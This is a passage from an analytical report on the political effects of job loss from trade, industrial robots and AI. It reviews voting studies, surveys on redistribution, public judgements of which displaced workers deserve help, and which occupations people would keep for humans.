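*Help for the Heartland?* finds that voters in the protected places nevertheless became more likely to support Trump in 2020. They may have expected the jobs to return later, or valued a president who took their side whatever the result. Either way, a politician could gain more from a tariff that created few jobs than from an aid program that most displaced workers never received. The effect of the 2025 tariffs is harder to measure by comparing places, because they cover almost everything and leave few places unaffected.

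### Would compensation have prevented the backlash?

Three studies of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), all of which Equitable Growth summarises, suggest that the reaction was weaker where more workers received help. That is what we would expect if lack of help drove the reaction.

Yotam Margalit studied the 2004 election, using applications for Trade Adjustment Assistance to measure how many jobs each area had lost to foreign competition. Voters punished President Bush's party more for these losses than for other job losses, and more still where the Labor Department had rejected a larger share of the applicants. Margalit ruled out the possibility that officials had been stricter in Democratic areas, which would have voted against Bush anyway.

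Sung Eun Kim and Krzysztof Pelc used 25 years of data to examine whether aid reduces the demand for protection. They found that fewer petitions for tariff relief came from counties where workers had a stronger record of winning Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA). Failed applications had no such effect, so the aid itself probably mattered, not just the habit of asking Washington for help.

Melinda Ritchie and Hye Young You found that in 2016 Trump did slightly worse in counties where the department had approved more TAA petitions, both in the Republican primary and in the general election. The primary result is harder to dismiss as a difference between Democratic and Republican counties, because it compares Trump with other Republicans, most of whom were friendlier to trade.

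None of the three proves that more aid would have stopped the tariffs. Counties that won approval may have had better organised unions, more competent state officials or clearer evidence of harm from imports, and any of these could also affect votes. A better test would use the chance differences between strict and lenient investigators, as Hyman did to measure TAA's effect on earnings. The effect on Trump's vote was also modest, although it could have been enough to decide the states he won by less than a point.

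Some evidence from Europe supports this. An earlier study by Duane Swank and Hans-Georg Betz, which Colantone and Stanig discuss, covered 83 elections in 16 countries in the 1980s and 1990s. It linked trade openness to radical-right success, but the link was weaker where the welfare state covered everyone. In *The Surge of Economic Nationalism in Western Europe* (2019), Colantone and Stanig conclude that governments' failure to deal with the unequal effects of economic shocks was a key reason for the rise of nationalist parties. But their 15 countries included Sweden, Finland and Austria, where radical-right parties won many votes despite generous benefits. Benefits can replace part of a lost wage, but they do not restore the factory or the shops and tax revenue that depended on it.

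Aid that quickly reached most displaced workers would probably have weakened the demand for tariffs without removing it. The United States never tried this, since Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) covered only a small part of the losses.

### Which losers moved policy?

Working-class voters eventually changed American trade policy, which is hard to explain if officials respond only to people of their own class. The long delay fits that explanation better, since presidents had a legal way to slow the imports and hardly used it while factory towns were losing their main employers. But the delay had other possible causes. Consumers gained from cheap goods, many American firms made money in China, and most economists expected displaced workers to find new jobs fairly soon.

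Where laid-off workers lived seems to have mattered more than their class. White factory layoffs were concentrated in the Midwest, which includes Michigan and Wisconsin, while non-white layoffs were concentrated in the South, where most states were safe for one party. A white car worker in Michigan and a Black textile worker in Alabama could lose similar jobs for the same reason, but only the first lived in a state that both parties needed to win. Legislators also shifted most in competitive districts.

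The choice of tariffs over aid also had little to do with what the workers most needed. Tariffs raise money for the Treasury and let a president act alone against a foreign rival, without having to decide which workers qualify for help. Aid costs money every year and needs continuing support in Congress, which let Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) lapse in 2022 while the 2018 tariffs were still in force.

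Secretaries and office clerks displaced by software would have difficulty influencing policy in the same way, because they are spread evenly across the country. If layoffs in services do leave votes unchanged, politicians in contested states will have less reason to compete for these workers' support than for steelworkers'.

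## How do workers threatened by automation vote, and what do they want?

American counties that gained more industrial robots moved towards Donald Trump in 2016, and western European workers exposed to automation moved towards the radical right. If political reactions to job losses depended on having someone to blame, we would expect a much weaker reaction to automation than to imports. Voters who lost out to imports could blame China and ask for a tariff, but people whose work goes to a machine have no such obvious target. In surveys, workers exposed to automation mostly ask for benefits and protection, though generous benefits were not the main offer of Trump or the radical right.

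### Robots and the vote

The statistics that researchers use define an industrial robot as a machine that works without an operator and can be reprogrammed for different tasks, such as welding or packing. American employers had about 1.7 robots per thousand workers in 2015. *Political machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018) tested whether robots affected the 2016 election. It measured exposure as the studies of imports did, but replaced the rise in imports with the rise in robots per thousand workers between 2011 and 2015. It then compared exposure with the change in the Republican vote from 2012 to 2016 in 3,108 counties.

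Exposure was 0.99 robots per thousand workers in a county at the 75th percentile and 0.33 in one at the 25th. The more exposed county swung 1.3 percentage points further towards Trump, but such counties also had less education and more unemployment. Frey and colleagues' preferred estimate controls for these and other differences, including exposure to Chinese imports, and compares only counties in the same state. It also uses each area's industries in 1980 to predict its exposure, which reduces distortion from recent local troubles. In this estimate, one extra robot per thousand workers adds 1.31 points to the Republican share, so the gap between the two counties is about 0.9 points (0.66 × 1.31). Autor and colleagues found a gap of the same size for Chinese imports, but over eight years rather than four.

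Frey and colleagues also calculated how the closest states would have voted if exposure to robots had risen less. The table gives Trump's lead in percentage points, with a minus sign where Clinton would have been ahead:

| State | Actual result | 10% less exposure | 75% less | 95% less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.22 | −0.20 | −2.92 | −3.75 |
| Wisconsin | 0.76 | 0.66 | −0.05 | −0.26 |
| Pennsylvania | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.15 | −0.01 |
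| Florida | 1.19 | 1.16 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

With almost no new robots, Clinton would have won the presidency by 278 electoral votes to 260, though her margin in Pennsylvania would have been only a hundredth of a point. Michigan's result shifts much more than other states', probably because carmakers use so many robots. This is a weakness because the study controls for manufacturing in general but not for carmaking, so anything else that turned car towns towards Trump could look like an effect of robots. The estimate also depends on the method. Using actual exposure instead of predicting it from the industries of 1980 reduces the effect of one robot to 0.55 points, less than half the original estimate.

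Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019), in *We Were the Robots*, studied 83 elections in 14 western European countries between the early 1990s and 2016. They predicted each country's robot adoption from adoption in other countries, because firms tend to buy robots when business is good, and good business could also affect votes. Where exposure to robots was one standard deviation higher, the radical right's vote share was 1.8 percentage points higher, a large effect given that these parties averaged 5.7% of the vote.

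To study individual voters, the researchers also built a measure of each person's exposure:

1. From labour surveys of the early 1990s, they estimated which occupations people of a given age, sex and education used to have in each region.
2. They used these patterns to predict what job each person in later surveys would probably have had before robots spread.
3. They scored each occupation by how easily machines could take it over.
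4. They multiplied the person's score by the country's pace of robot adoption in the two years before the election.

A young man without a degree in a carmaking region scores high for exposure to automation even if he now delivers meals, because men like him used to work on assembly lines. The measure therefore includes people who never got a factory job and so don't appear in layoff counts. That makes it a useful precedent for AI, which so far has probably affected hiring most.

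Among about 98,000 voters, one standard deviation more exposure to automation raised the chance of voting for the radical right by 1.3 to 2.8 percentage points, depending on how the researchers scored occupations. More exposed people were also less likely to have a permanent contract, less satisfied with democracy and less confident that they could influence politics. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021), a later article by the same team, found that the link with voting held after they controlled for hostility to immigrants, cultural traditionalism, fear of losing status and exposure to globalisation. Bocconi University, where all three work, puts the voting gap between people at the 25th and 75th percentiles of exposure at 3.5 points.

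These estimates may still be too high. The measure depends on age, sex and education, and the 2019 version does not control for them separately. Less educated men vote for the radical right for many reasons, and the estimated effect of robots could partly reflect those reasons.

In the 2019 version, the left gained nothing from exposure to robots, and the mainstream left may have lost votes, even though left-wing parties usually promise more generous benefits, which might be expected to attract workers who fear unemployment. Ladreit (2022) points out in *Automation and Public Policy Preferences* that the 2021 article did find a gain for the radical left, though a smaller one than for the radical right. Anelli and colleagues offer the same explanation for the left's weak results as for imports, that voters no longer believed promises of compensation. They add that unions, which had linked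 the left to manual workers, lost members as factories automated.

Voters may also blame other people for job losses caused by automation. Anelli and colleagues describe an experiment by Gamez-Djokic and Waytz in which people had to decide whom a company should lay off. They chose more immigrants when the reason was automation than when it was a general restructuring. The blame explanation may therefore be correct about voters wanting a culprit but incorrect about them identifying the real cause of the losses.

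### People who still have their jobs

Most workers exposed to automation never lose their jobs to it. Kurer (2020), in *The Declining Middle*, studied routine workers, such as clerks and machine operators, whose work follows set procedures and is therefore easier to automate. They make up 25% to 30% of the workforce in rich democracies. Their occupations shrink mainly because people leave or retire and employers hire fewer replacements. Many routine workers keep their jobs until retirement while other groups catch up with them or pull further ahead.

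Kurer followed the jobs and votes of the same people over time in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, comparing those who stayed in routine work with those who left it. Workers' fear of losing their place in society, rather than unemployment or hardship, drove support for right-wing populist parties. According to INET Oxford's *The Declining Middle*, a summary of a talk on the same research, this support faded once people left routine work, whether their situation improved or got worse. People who lost their jobs made economic demands instead. *Who Is Left Behind?*, which measures where people rank by income, also links radical-right voting to a loss of economic status, as distinct from worsening finances.

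Survey data from 11 western European countries show a similar divide. People in occupations with an automation risk of 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, were about four percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than people in occupations with a risk of 0, and 16 points less likely to vote for the main right-wing parties. The link with the radical right was clear among people who said they could cope or live comfortably on their income, but not among those who found it difficult. People in the greatest difficulty were more likely to abstain.

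Kurer suggests that traditional welfare policy may do little to stop right-wing populism. This seems to conflict with the studies of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), in which the political reaction was weaker where more workers received aid. Both can be true, because aid may weaken the reaction in a town where a plant has closed, but a clerk who is still employed has no lost wages for it to replace.

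Some workers also value their jobs for more than the income. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026, with support from the AI company Google DeepMind. One worker in five said they would not give up their job even for a guaranteed income of 120% of their salary. This share differed little between white-collar workers (21%) and blue-collar workers (17%).

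Jacobs also sorted workers by what they valued most in a job. Those who worked mainly for pay were the most in favour of redistribution, government action to reduce differences in income. But among people who valued purpose, company or status, political pessimism rose more sharply with the expectation that AI would harm jobs in their industry. They were also increasingly likely to say that the political system was rigged. This fits Kurer's account, although a single survey cannot show whether fear of AI makes people pessimistic or pessimists are more afraid of AI.

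### What do exposed workers ask for?

In surveys, workers exposed to automation ask for more help. Thewissen and Rueda (2019) found that people whose jobs were at greater risk of automation were more supportive of redistribution, and much of the later research builds on their study. For *Preferred policy responses to technological change* (2022), Busemeyer, Gandenberger and colleagues asked people about particular policies in 24 countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Those who feared losing their job to technology favoured measures that would help or protect them soon, such as higher unemployment benefits or a tax on robots and technology companies. They were less keen on spending for education and retraining.

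Busemeyer and colleagues think workers prefer cash because its value is certain. Retraining may not lead to a job, and some employers take it as a sign that an applicant has struggled. The mixed results of training under TAA suggest workers' caution about retraining is reasonable.

This evidence doesn't prove that fear of automation makes people want a larger welfare state. People who are anxious in general might worry more about their jobs and also want a larger welfare state for other reasons. Experiments can distinguish between these explanations, and several have found that giving people information about automation hardly changes which policies they want.

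In the summer of 2022, Ladreit had 2,977 Americans read a news story about a food manufacturer that was laying off a fifth of its workforce. One group was given no cause for the layoffs, while others read that machines would take over part of the production. Those who read about machines did not support retraining, financial help, taxes on firms or regulation any more than the first group did. They worried more about American jobs, but no more about their own. They were also more likely to think that companies were justified in automating.

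Support for retraining and financial help was close to 75% whatever the cause of the layoffs, which left limited room for it to rise. Ladreit's experiment therefore measures whether people want more help for workers replaced by machines than for other laid-off workers, not whether they want help at all.

When the story gave no cause for the layoffs, participants who said they had once lost a job to robots or foreign competition were more likely than others to support tariffs and limits on immigration. The difference disappeared when the story mentioned automation. Ladreit concludes that mistaken beliefs about the cause of job losses explain part of the turn against trade and immigration where robots have spread. If so, clearer information might weaken demand for tariffs without creating demand for other policies.

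People may also want to slow the technology down rather than receive money. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) describes an experiment by Gallego and co-authors in which participants read about the risks of new technology. They did not ask for more compensation, but became more supportive of measures to slow its spread. In an American experiment by Wu, which Ladreit describes, a story about automation also increased support for limits on companies' use of new technology. A survey with questions only about benefits and taxes would miss this reaction.

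Information can have a stronger effect when it is more personal. Golin and Rauh (2023), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, asked 4,284 American workers how likely they were to lose their job, or fail to find one, because of automation or AI within ten years. The average answer was 35%. Some participants then learned the average answer from an earlier survey of people in their occupation, which was lower than some of them had estimated for themselves and higher than others had.

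Being told that the risk of automation was higher than they had guessed made people want higher taxes and a larger universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. When the stated risk was 50 to 100 percentage points above a person's guess, the preferred tax rate rose by four points and the preferred basic income more than doubled. People also became more supportive of government-funded retraining and more likely to say they would join a union, but no more likely to plan to retrain or change occupation themselves.

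Most of these results make sense if people respond to their own risk rather than to automation in general. Ladreit's story about a food factory gave an accountant or a nurse no reason to expect a layoff, whereas Golin and Rauh told people about their own line of work. Even then, only very bad news had a large effect, and probably few people received it. One experiment does not fit this explanation. Ladreit reports that Zhang told Americans how likely they were to lose their own jobs to automation, and that their views on redistribution, trade and immigration did not change.

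The survey correlations also seem to overstate the effect of fear. Among Golin and Rauh's participants who received no information, those with no fear of automation wanted an average income tax below 15%, and those certain of losing their job wanted about 33%. If fear alone explained that gap of at least 18 points, an increase of 50 to 100 percentage points in the risk should raise the preferred rate by at least 9 to 18 points, but it rose by four. This comparison may understate the effect of fear, since some participants may not have believed the risk figure they were given, but much of the gap probably has other causes.

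### Do office workers respond to AI in the same way?

Graduates and high earners usually prefer investment in skills to benefits, and most have gained from computers so far. Busemeyer and colleagues found that those who feel personally at risk hold this preference less strongly and move towards the compensation and protection that other threatened workers want. A programmer and a machine operator could then support the same policies, which the researchers call a possible basis for a coalition across classes.

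Some well-paid people were already worried before ChatGPT became widely known. In Golin and Rauh's survey, published in January 2023, workers under 40 in the top tenth of earners put their risk of losing a job to automation at nearly 50%, compared with less than 30% for older workers with similar pay. People who prepared food or drove and moved goods also put their risk at nearly 50%, and less educated people gave higher estimates on average than more educated people.

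Using generative AI can have a different effect from reading about risk. In July 2023, Haslberger and colleagues gave 1,041 working-age British adults three office tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging which of two texts was more persuasive, and answering questions about a difficult passage. The researchers encouraged about half to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to.

Participants encouraged to use ChatGPT were no more afraid for their jobs afterwards. They saw AI as more useful to themselves and to society and were less supportive of government limits on its use, but they wanted government to do more for workers. The 2024 draft describes this as a general move to the left. The published version, *Rage against the machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia 2025), reports more support for "activating" policies, which help people into work through measures such as retraining.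 Haslberger and colleagues suggest participants were thinking of others who might lose out.

Workers who fear automation respond in almost the opposite way, wanting cash and protection rather than training. The difference may not last. All the participants already had ChatGPT accounts when most British people had never used it, so they may have expected to benefit from AI. They also used a chatbot that helped them with short tasks, and people who watch a 2026 model do most of a day's work may feel more threatened.

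In a representative British survey, Green, Grant and colleagues (2025, *Linking artificial intelligence job exposure to expectations*) found that 24% of workers expected AI to harm them at work and 10% expected to benefit. These expectations only partly matched experts' ratings of how exposed each occupation was, and also varied with education, sex, age and sector. Workers who expected harm and those who expected to benefit supported redistribution to a similar degree, but disagreed about immigration and about investment in education and training.

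People who expect to gain from AI may therefore be willing to support redistribution to those who expect to lose. The disagreement about immigration is more like the political response to robots. *How does AI occupational exposure impact workers' political behaviour?* uses European Social Survey data from 26 countries and finds more support for the radical right among people in occupations exposed to AI. It attributes this link to falling trust in politics and a tendency to blame migration.

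That suggests that the radical right could gain voters among office workers as well as factory workers, but the evidence is indirect. The interviews took place between 2016 and 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, so hardly anyone could have been reacting to a language model. The measure of exposure compares the tasks of each occupation with what AI patents describe. People in exposed occupations may have been reacting to older office software, or may have had other reasons for their votes.

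Beliefs about AI may also affect how people see democracy. AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* describes research by Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, who analysed answers from more than 37,000 people in 38 European countries. In most countries, the prevailing view was that AI destroys more jobs than it creates. People who held this view were less satisfied with democracy and less active in politics. In experiments in Britain and the United States, participants read about a future in which AI either replaced workers or created jobs. Those who read about replacement trusted democratic institutions less and were less willing to get involved in decisions about AI.

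The experiments show that a story about the future can briefly lower trust, but it is unclear from them whether the effect lasts until an election. They do suggest that AI can affect politics before it causes many layoffs. However, people who lose trust and withdraw from politics will put less pressure on governments than factory workers who keep voting.

### Would threatened graduates have more influence than factory workers?

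American graduates vote at higher rates than people without degrees, so politicians have more reason to fear their anger. But a threat to their jobs could reduce their turnout. In Golin and Rauh's experiment, bad news about automation made people less inclined to vote in the next presidential election, and good news made them more inclined. Graduates with savings may be less likely to stop voting than workers already in financial trouble, who were most likely to abstain in the European data.

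Party loyalty may matter more than turnout. Trump won white voters without a degree by a wider margin in 2016 than any candidate since 1980, which gave both parties a reason to compete for factory workers. Graduates in the United States now lean towards the Democrats. Anelli and colleagues note that many professionals in Europe support the mainstream left for its liberal social values rather than its economic policies. Even if software threatens their work, people with such values are unlikely to move to a radical-right party. They could support a different candidate within their own party, or stay loyal and have little influence because the party takes their votes for granted.

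Graduates in the private sector may be less predictable. High earners are more divided between the parties than they used to be. A financial analyst who has voted for low taxes might think differently about unemployment benefits after a year without work. In the United States, these benefits replace only a small part of a high salary, so laid-off high earners could receive much less than they expected.

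Where many professionals live probably reduces their electoral influence. Robots spread fastest in carmaking areas, and several of these are in states that either party can win. Many programmers and analysts live around San Francisco, Seattle, New York and Boston, where the Democrats usually win easily. But the suburbs of Atlanta, Phoenix and Philadelphia also have many graduates, and their states have recently changed hands in presidential elections. A loss of professional jobs there could matter as much politically as a factory closure in Michigan, though it would be harder to see.

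Clerical workers lack most of these advantages. They are spread out geographically, and few have a degree. Most are women, and in the European data of Anelli and colleagues, women were 1.7 percentage points less likely than men of the same age and education to vote for the radical right. Threatened secretaries may therefore be less likely than threatened machinists to join the kind of voter revolt that made politicians notice factory towns.

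## Whose lost jobs does the public think deserve help or protection?

Displaced workers who are too scattered to swing an election, such as secretaries, depend on the sympathy of people whose own jobs are safe. In experiments, people prefer to give money to unemployed workers without degrees, which makes it harder for officials who help analysts before typists to say they are following public opinion. But people are less willing to protect the jobs of workers without degrees from machines, and the jobs they most want to keep for humans include some that need degrees and some that don't.

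### A degree reduces sympathy

Diessner, Durazzi and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of class in *Welfare state deservingness in the era of mass higher education*. They showed 3,916 Americans pairs of invented workers who had recently lost their jobs and asked which of the two should receive more income assistance from the government. The workers differed in age, sex, education and their parents' social class. All had worked full-time for about $60,000 a year, roughly the American median, so respondents could not take a degree as a sign of higher pay. A college degree reduced a worker's chance of being chosen by 10 percentage points.

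Respondents also rated each worker separately from 0 to 10 and again gave graduates lower scores, so the result is not only due to people having to choose between workers. It also held when Diessner and colleagues repeated one pair in reverse order and dropped everyone who gave inconsistent answers.

The class of a worker's parents had a larger effect than the worker's own education. Respondents chose workers from upper-class families about 20 percentage points less often than those from middle-class families and about 40 points less often than those from lower-class families, perhaps because they assumed that rich parents would help. They also favoured women over men and older workers over younger ones.

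Researchers who study deservingness, the public's judgement of how strong a claim someone has to government help, usually explain it by five criteria:

- **Control:** people have a stronger claim if they are not responsible for their situation.
- **Attitude:** they have a stronger claim if they seem grateful and willing to follow the rules.
- **Reciprocity:** it helps to have contributed to society, for example through years of work.
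- **Identity:** people favour those they see as members of their own group.
- **Need:** the poorer or sicker someone is, the stronger the claim.

Two of these criteria give opposite predictions about education. Graduates seem to need less help if they can easily find another job. But people without degrees may seem partly responsible for their unemployment if they chose not to go to college. One might expect the second view to be common in the United States, where politicians have promoted college for decades as the way to a good job.

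Need mattered more to respondents than investment in skills. Among those who strongly believed that graduates find new jobs more easily, a degree reduced a worker's chances of being chosen more than twice as much as it did among the rest. Those who strongly believed that graduates had invested more in their skills still favoured the worker without a degree, but by a slightly smaller margin.

Respondents with degrees also preferred to help people without degrees, though less strongly than other respondents did, so group loyalty does not explain the result either. This counts against the class explanation, which assumes that educated officials favour people like themselves. Still, most respondents probably lacked the personal ties to lawyers and analysts that many legislators have.

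The experiment did not specify the hypothetical workers' occupations, so it cannot show how the public would choose between a secretary and a programmer. A graduate earning $60,000 could be a social worker or a junior analyst. Many professionals earn far more, which would probably reduce sympathy for them further.

### Would AI layoffs change this?

Diessner and colleagues also tested whether information about technology changes people's sympathies. Before choosing between workers, half the sample read that computers, smartphones and e-mail had improved the prospects of graduates and worsened those of everyone else. Reading this increased the disadvantage of having a degree by another 2.6 points.

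The reason for this effect is less clear. The text made people more likely to say that graduates had gained from computers, but did not significantly change their views on how easily graduates find new jobs. If need alone explained the effect, their views on finding new jobs should have changed most.

The researchers left AI out of the text because economists did not yet agree on whom it would harm. They ran the survey in October 2024, before employers regularly named AI in layoff announcements. Since then, more white-collar workers see themselves as vulnerable. In Jacobs's 2026 survey, 40% of white-collar workers thought AI or automation was at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. Graduates also made up nearly 37% of unemployed Americans at the start of 2026, the highest share on record, although this is partly because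 more of the workforce now has a degree.

If the public comes to believe that unemployed analysts will struggle to find work, it should become more willing to help them. But the 2024 results suggest that sympathy would become more equal rather than favour graduates, because even respondents who doubted that graduates find work more easily did not prefer them to other workers. Diessner and colleagues also point out that beliefs about who gains from technology may change slowly. Workers' fears about their own jobs could therefore rise well before the public feels much sympathy for professionals.

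### The cause of the loss

People also care about why a job disappeared. In the summer of 2018, Di Tella and Rodrik (2020), in *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection*, gave Americans a news story about a garment plant with 900 workers. In most versions the plant was about to close, but the reason differed. A control group read about the plant's plans for the year, with no mention of job losses. Everyone then chose one response for the federal government: do nothing, give financial assistance such as unemployment benefit or training, or restrict garment imports. The table shows how many of the 5,685 respondents chose import restrictions, after adjustment for their personal characteristics and politics:

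| Cause of the closure in the story | Share choosing import restrictions |
|---|---|
| No closure | 9% |
| Bad management | 10% |
| New technology | 14% |
| Lower demand for the plant's products | 15% |
| Production moves to France | 23% |
| Production moves to Cambodia | 29% |
| Production moves to Cambodia, with a mention of labour abuses | 29% |

About 70% of the control group chose financial assistance, and news of a closure raised this share by at most a tenth. Demand for import restrictions rose by between 20% and 200%, depending on the cause. When production moved abroad, fewer people chose financial assistance than in the control group, partly because respondents could give only one answer. Anyone who began to want a tariff as well as unemployment benefit had to choose between them.

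Bad management was the only cause of job loss that clearly increased support for financial assistance. Respondents apparently did not want to reward managers for their mistakes with a tariff, which helps a plant's owners as well as its workers.

More people also wanted to restrict imports when machines had caused the closure, even though a tariff would do nothing about the machines. Respondents could not choose to limit the technology itself, so some may have chosen tariffs as the closest available way to protect jobs. But the missing option may not fully explain the preference. Wu (2023), in *Restrict foreigners, not robots*, reports that Americans have viewed technology favourably for at least a decade, despite worrying about lost jobs. Wu argues that they respond to the threat of automation by supporting policies against outsiders, which they hope will improve wages and employment for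 American workers.

Reactions also depended on politics and education. In Di Tella and Rodrik's experiment, a story about production moving abroad increased support for import restrictions by 33 points among Trump supporters but only 9 points among Clinton supporters. The story had less than half as much effect on people with postgraduate degrees as on everyone else.

All the displaced workers in these stories worked in a garment factory. The experiment therefore shows that the cause of job loss matters when the workers' class stays the same, but it doesn't test whether Americans would want the same protection for programmers or claims clerks. The anger over offshored programming jobs in 2004 suggests they might.

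### Automation and offshoring in Spain

A Spanish study, *Automation versus openness*, surveyed 3,100 people of working age in late 2018. Respondents imagined a company that was dismissing almost all its workers and moving production to another part of Spain, to Portugal or to China. In some versions the company would hire new workers there, and in others robots would do all the work. Respondents judged three policies separately rather than choosing only one. About 79% supported training for the dismissed workers, 57% supported compensation and 51% wanted the government to stop the change.

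Support for training and compensation was much the same whatever the cause of the job losses, but more people wanted to stop the company when it was hiring foreigners. Support for stopping it was 48% when the new workers were in Spain, 55% when they were in Portugal and 57% when they were in China. Robots did not clearly increase support for stopping the company, even when they were in China. Because respondents could support all three policies, these results make it more likely that the American preference for restricting foreign competition is real, and that the fall in support for financial assistance came at least partly from respondents having to choose between policies.

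Respondents in the study also chose which of two unemployed people should have priority for a guaranteed income. They were about 20 percentage points more likely to choose someone who had lost a job to robots or software than someone dismissed for low productivity. But they treated people who had lost jobs to technology, offshoring and bad management almost equally. They also favoured less educated workers and those with lower salaries, so the preference for people without degrees is not only American.

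American evidence on blame helps to explain why these causes made so little difference to compensation. In an experiment for *Public support for assistance for workers displaced by technology*, Werfel, Witko and Heinrich varied whether a machine, a foreign worker or another American had replaced someone. Their nationally representative sample blamed workers less for losing their jobs to machines or foreigners than to other Americans, perhaps because respondents saw competition between Americans as fair. Respondents who blamed workers less also tended to support unemployment benefits for them more strongly.

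Public support for compensating workers seems to depend more on whether they could have kept their jobs by working harder than on whether a machine or a foreign worker replaced them. Other things being equal, the public would probably support benefits for a clerk displaced by AI about as much as for a machinist displaced by imports. However, support for restricting imports is likely to be much stronger than support for restricting AI.

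### Why people restrict imports but not machines

One explanation for this difference is that people want their own country to make things and sell them abroad. Chaudoin and Mangini (2021), in *Why Populists Neglect Automation*, start with a change that raises total income but harms some workers. Suppose the winners gain 100 and the losers lose 80. The government can move money from winners to losers, or it can restrict the cause, which reduces both the gains and the losses. In their model, the two groups end up with

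winners' income = I + αA(p) − t

losers' income = I + (1 − α)A(p) + ℓ(t)

I is each group's income before the change, and A is the net gain to society, which is 20 in the example before any restriction. How unevenly the gains and losses fall is measured by α, which is 5 in the example because the winners gain 5 × 20 = 100 and the losers lose 4 × 20 = 80. The strictness of the restriction is p, and A shrinks as p rises. The government takes t from the winners, but the losers receive a smaller amount, ℓ(t), because taxes and benefits have costs.

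Voters who care only about incomes will choose the least wasteful mix of restrictions and payments to workers. Economic nationalists, who want their country to be self-sufficient, also care about the method. They like import restrictions for their own sake, and they see less need for payments because a tariff saves some jobs. But they dislike restrictions on American technology, which could weaken an export industry, so they would rather allow the technology and compensate the workers it displaces.

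Chaudoin and Mangini showed people a news article about layoffs at a car plant, varying whether machines or other workers took the jobs and whether the competition came from inside or outside the United States. Compared with offshoring, American automation made people put more weight on payments such as unemployment benefits and less on restrictions. When the machines came from foreign firms, people put more weight on limiting them. When the jobs moved to another American state, people again put more weight on payments.

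This measures the balance between the two policies, not how much help people wanted overall. Respondents may also have disliked foreign firms for reasons unrelated to self-sufficiency. But the results suggest that people are willing to restrict a machine if it seems foreign. If so, Americans would be slower to limit AI from Anthropic or OpenAI than AI from a Chinese company, even if both displaced the same office clerks.

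Politicians have reinforced this difference. Chaudoin and Mangini counted at least 528 tweets by Trump up to April 2020 that mentioned trade or tariffs, but only 29 that mentioned automation, robots or technology. Trump's supporters agreed on limiting imports, but limits on American machines would have divided them.

### Lower prices make automation seem fairer

*Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss* (Magistro, Loewen and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which about 8,000 people in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States read about a firm introducing new computer technology. Some read only about lost jobs and lower wages, while others also read about new jobs and possible price cuts. Respondents then judged eight policies, including retraining, social spending, a basic income, job guarantees and a tax on automation.

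Retraining was the most popular policy whatever people had read, and restrictions on trade and on skilled immigration were the least popular. Support for import restrictions surged in the garment-plant experiment, but even there, far more people chose financial assistance than tariffs. Support for tariffs starts low and rises sharply when people hear about foreign competition, whereas support for help is high and changes little. A politician looking for an issue that changes voters' minds therefore has more to gain from campaigning on imports than on retraining.

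People considered automation fairer when they learned about its benefits. Price cuts had the largest effect, ahead of changes in jobs and wages. People were much more likely to consider a firm's decision to automate fair if its products became 20% to 50% cheaper. It made little difference whether the firm produced cars, planes, smartphones or vaccines.

This could matter for professionals whose services are expensive. If AI makes legal advice or accounting much cheaper, many customers may see the change as fair even if lawyers and accountants lose their jobs. By contrast, replacing a claims clerk may lower an insurance premium by too little for anyone to notice. But the products in the experiment were all manufactured goods, and people may feel differently about a service that depends on personal trust.

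### Which jobs would people keep for humans?

Simon Friis and James Riley asked Americans which jobs AI should be allowed to do. Their 2025 study covered 940 occupations and 2,357 adults, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Each person read the official descriptions of ten randomly chosen occupations and said whether AI should assist the workers or fully automate their main tasks. They answered first for the AI available at the time, then for an imagined AI that could outperform humans at a much lower cost.

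With the AI of the day, a majority supported automation in 30% of occupations. With the better and cheaper AI, the share of occupations with majority support rose to 58%. Each occupation received only about 25 ratings, so the results for any single job are rough, but the overall rise is much more certain. *Morally Repugnant AI?*, a seminar presentation by Downes, Cranefield and Wu (2026) that discusses the study, gives margins of error of about three percentage points for both figures.

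Much of the opposition to automation therefore depends on how well AI works. In 2025, people answering the second question had to imagine a level of AI performance that was still some way off for most jobs. It is now much closer for a good deal of office work, so public support for protecting those jobs may already have fallen.

People objected to AI doing some jobs however good it was. As Downes and colleagues describe, Friis and Riley measured moral objections with seven statements, including one about feeling betrayed on learning that an employer used AI for the work. They counted an occupation as morally protected if its average score was clearly above the midpoint of the scale, and about 12% of occupations met that threshold.

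The occupations named in the institute's summary do not divide neatly by class:

| Occupation | Usual class of worker | Public reaction to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clergy | Professional | Off limits |
| Therapists | Professional | Off limits |
| School psychologists | Professional | Moral objections, though AI could do much of the work |
| Fraud examiners | Professional | Moral objections, though AI could do much of the work |
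| Childcare workers | Service worker, often without a degree | Off limits |
| Transportation planners | Professional | Acceptable |
| Clerks and data entry keyers | Clerical | Acceptable |
| Cashiers | Service worker, usually without a degree | Acceptable, even ahead of what AI can do |
| Conveyor operators | Blue-collar | Acceptable, even ahead of what AI can do |

The Harvard Business School AI Institute links the protected jobs to caregiving, emotional work, public speaking and spiritual leadership. A low-paid childcare worker has this protection, but a transportation planner with a degree does not. Many of the protected jobs listed are professional ones, but there are too few examples to show whether professionals are more likely to be protected overall. Clerical workers have little to gain from this protection, since most of their work involves records and schedules rather than care.

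Even a protected occupation can lose much of its work. Downes and colleagues asked academics and communications professionals how they used generative AI, and found that they made moral distinctions between tasks rather than between whole jobs. One academic was happy to let AI pick out the key points for a lecture but would not let it write the lecture, because "that wouldn't be my contribution". People might likewise insist on a human therapist but accept software that writes up the notes, so a clinic could keep its therapists and replace its secretaries.

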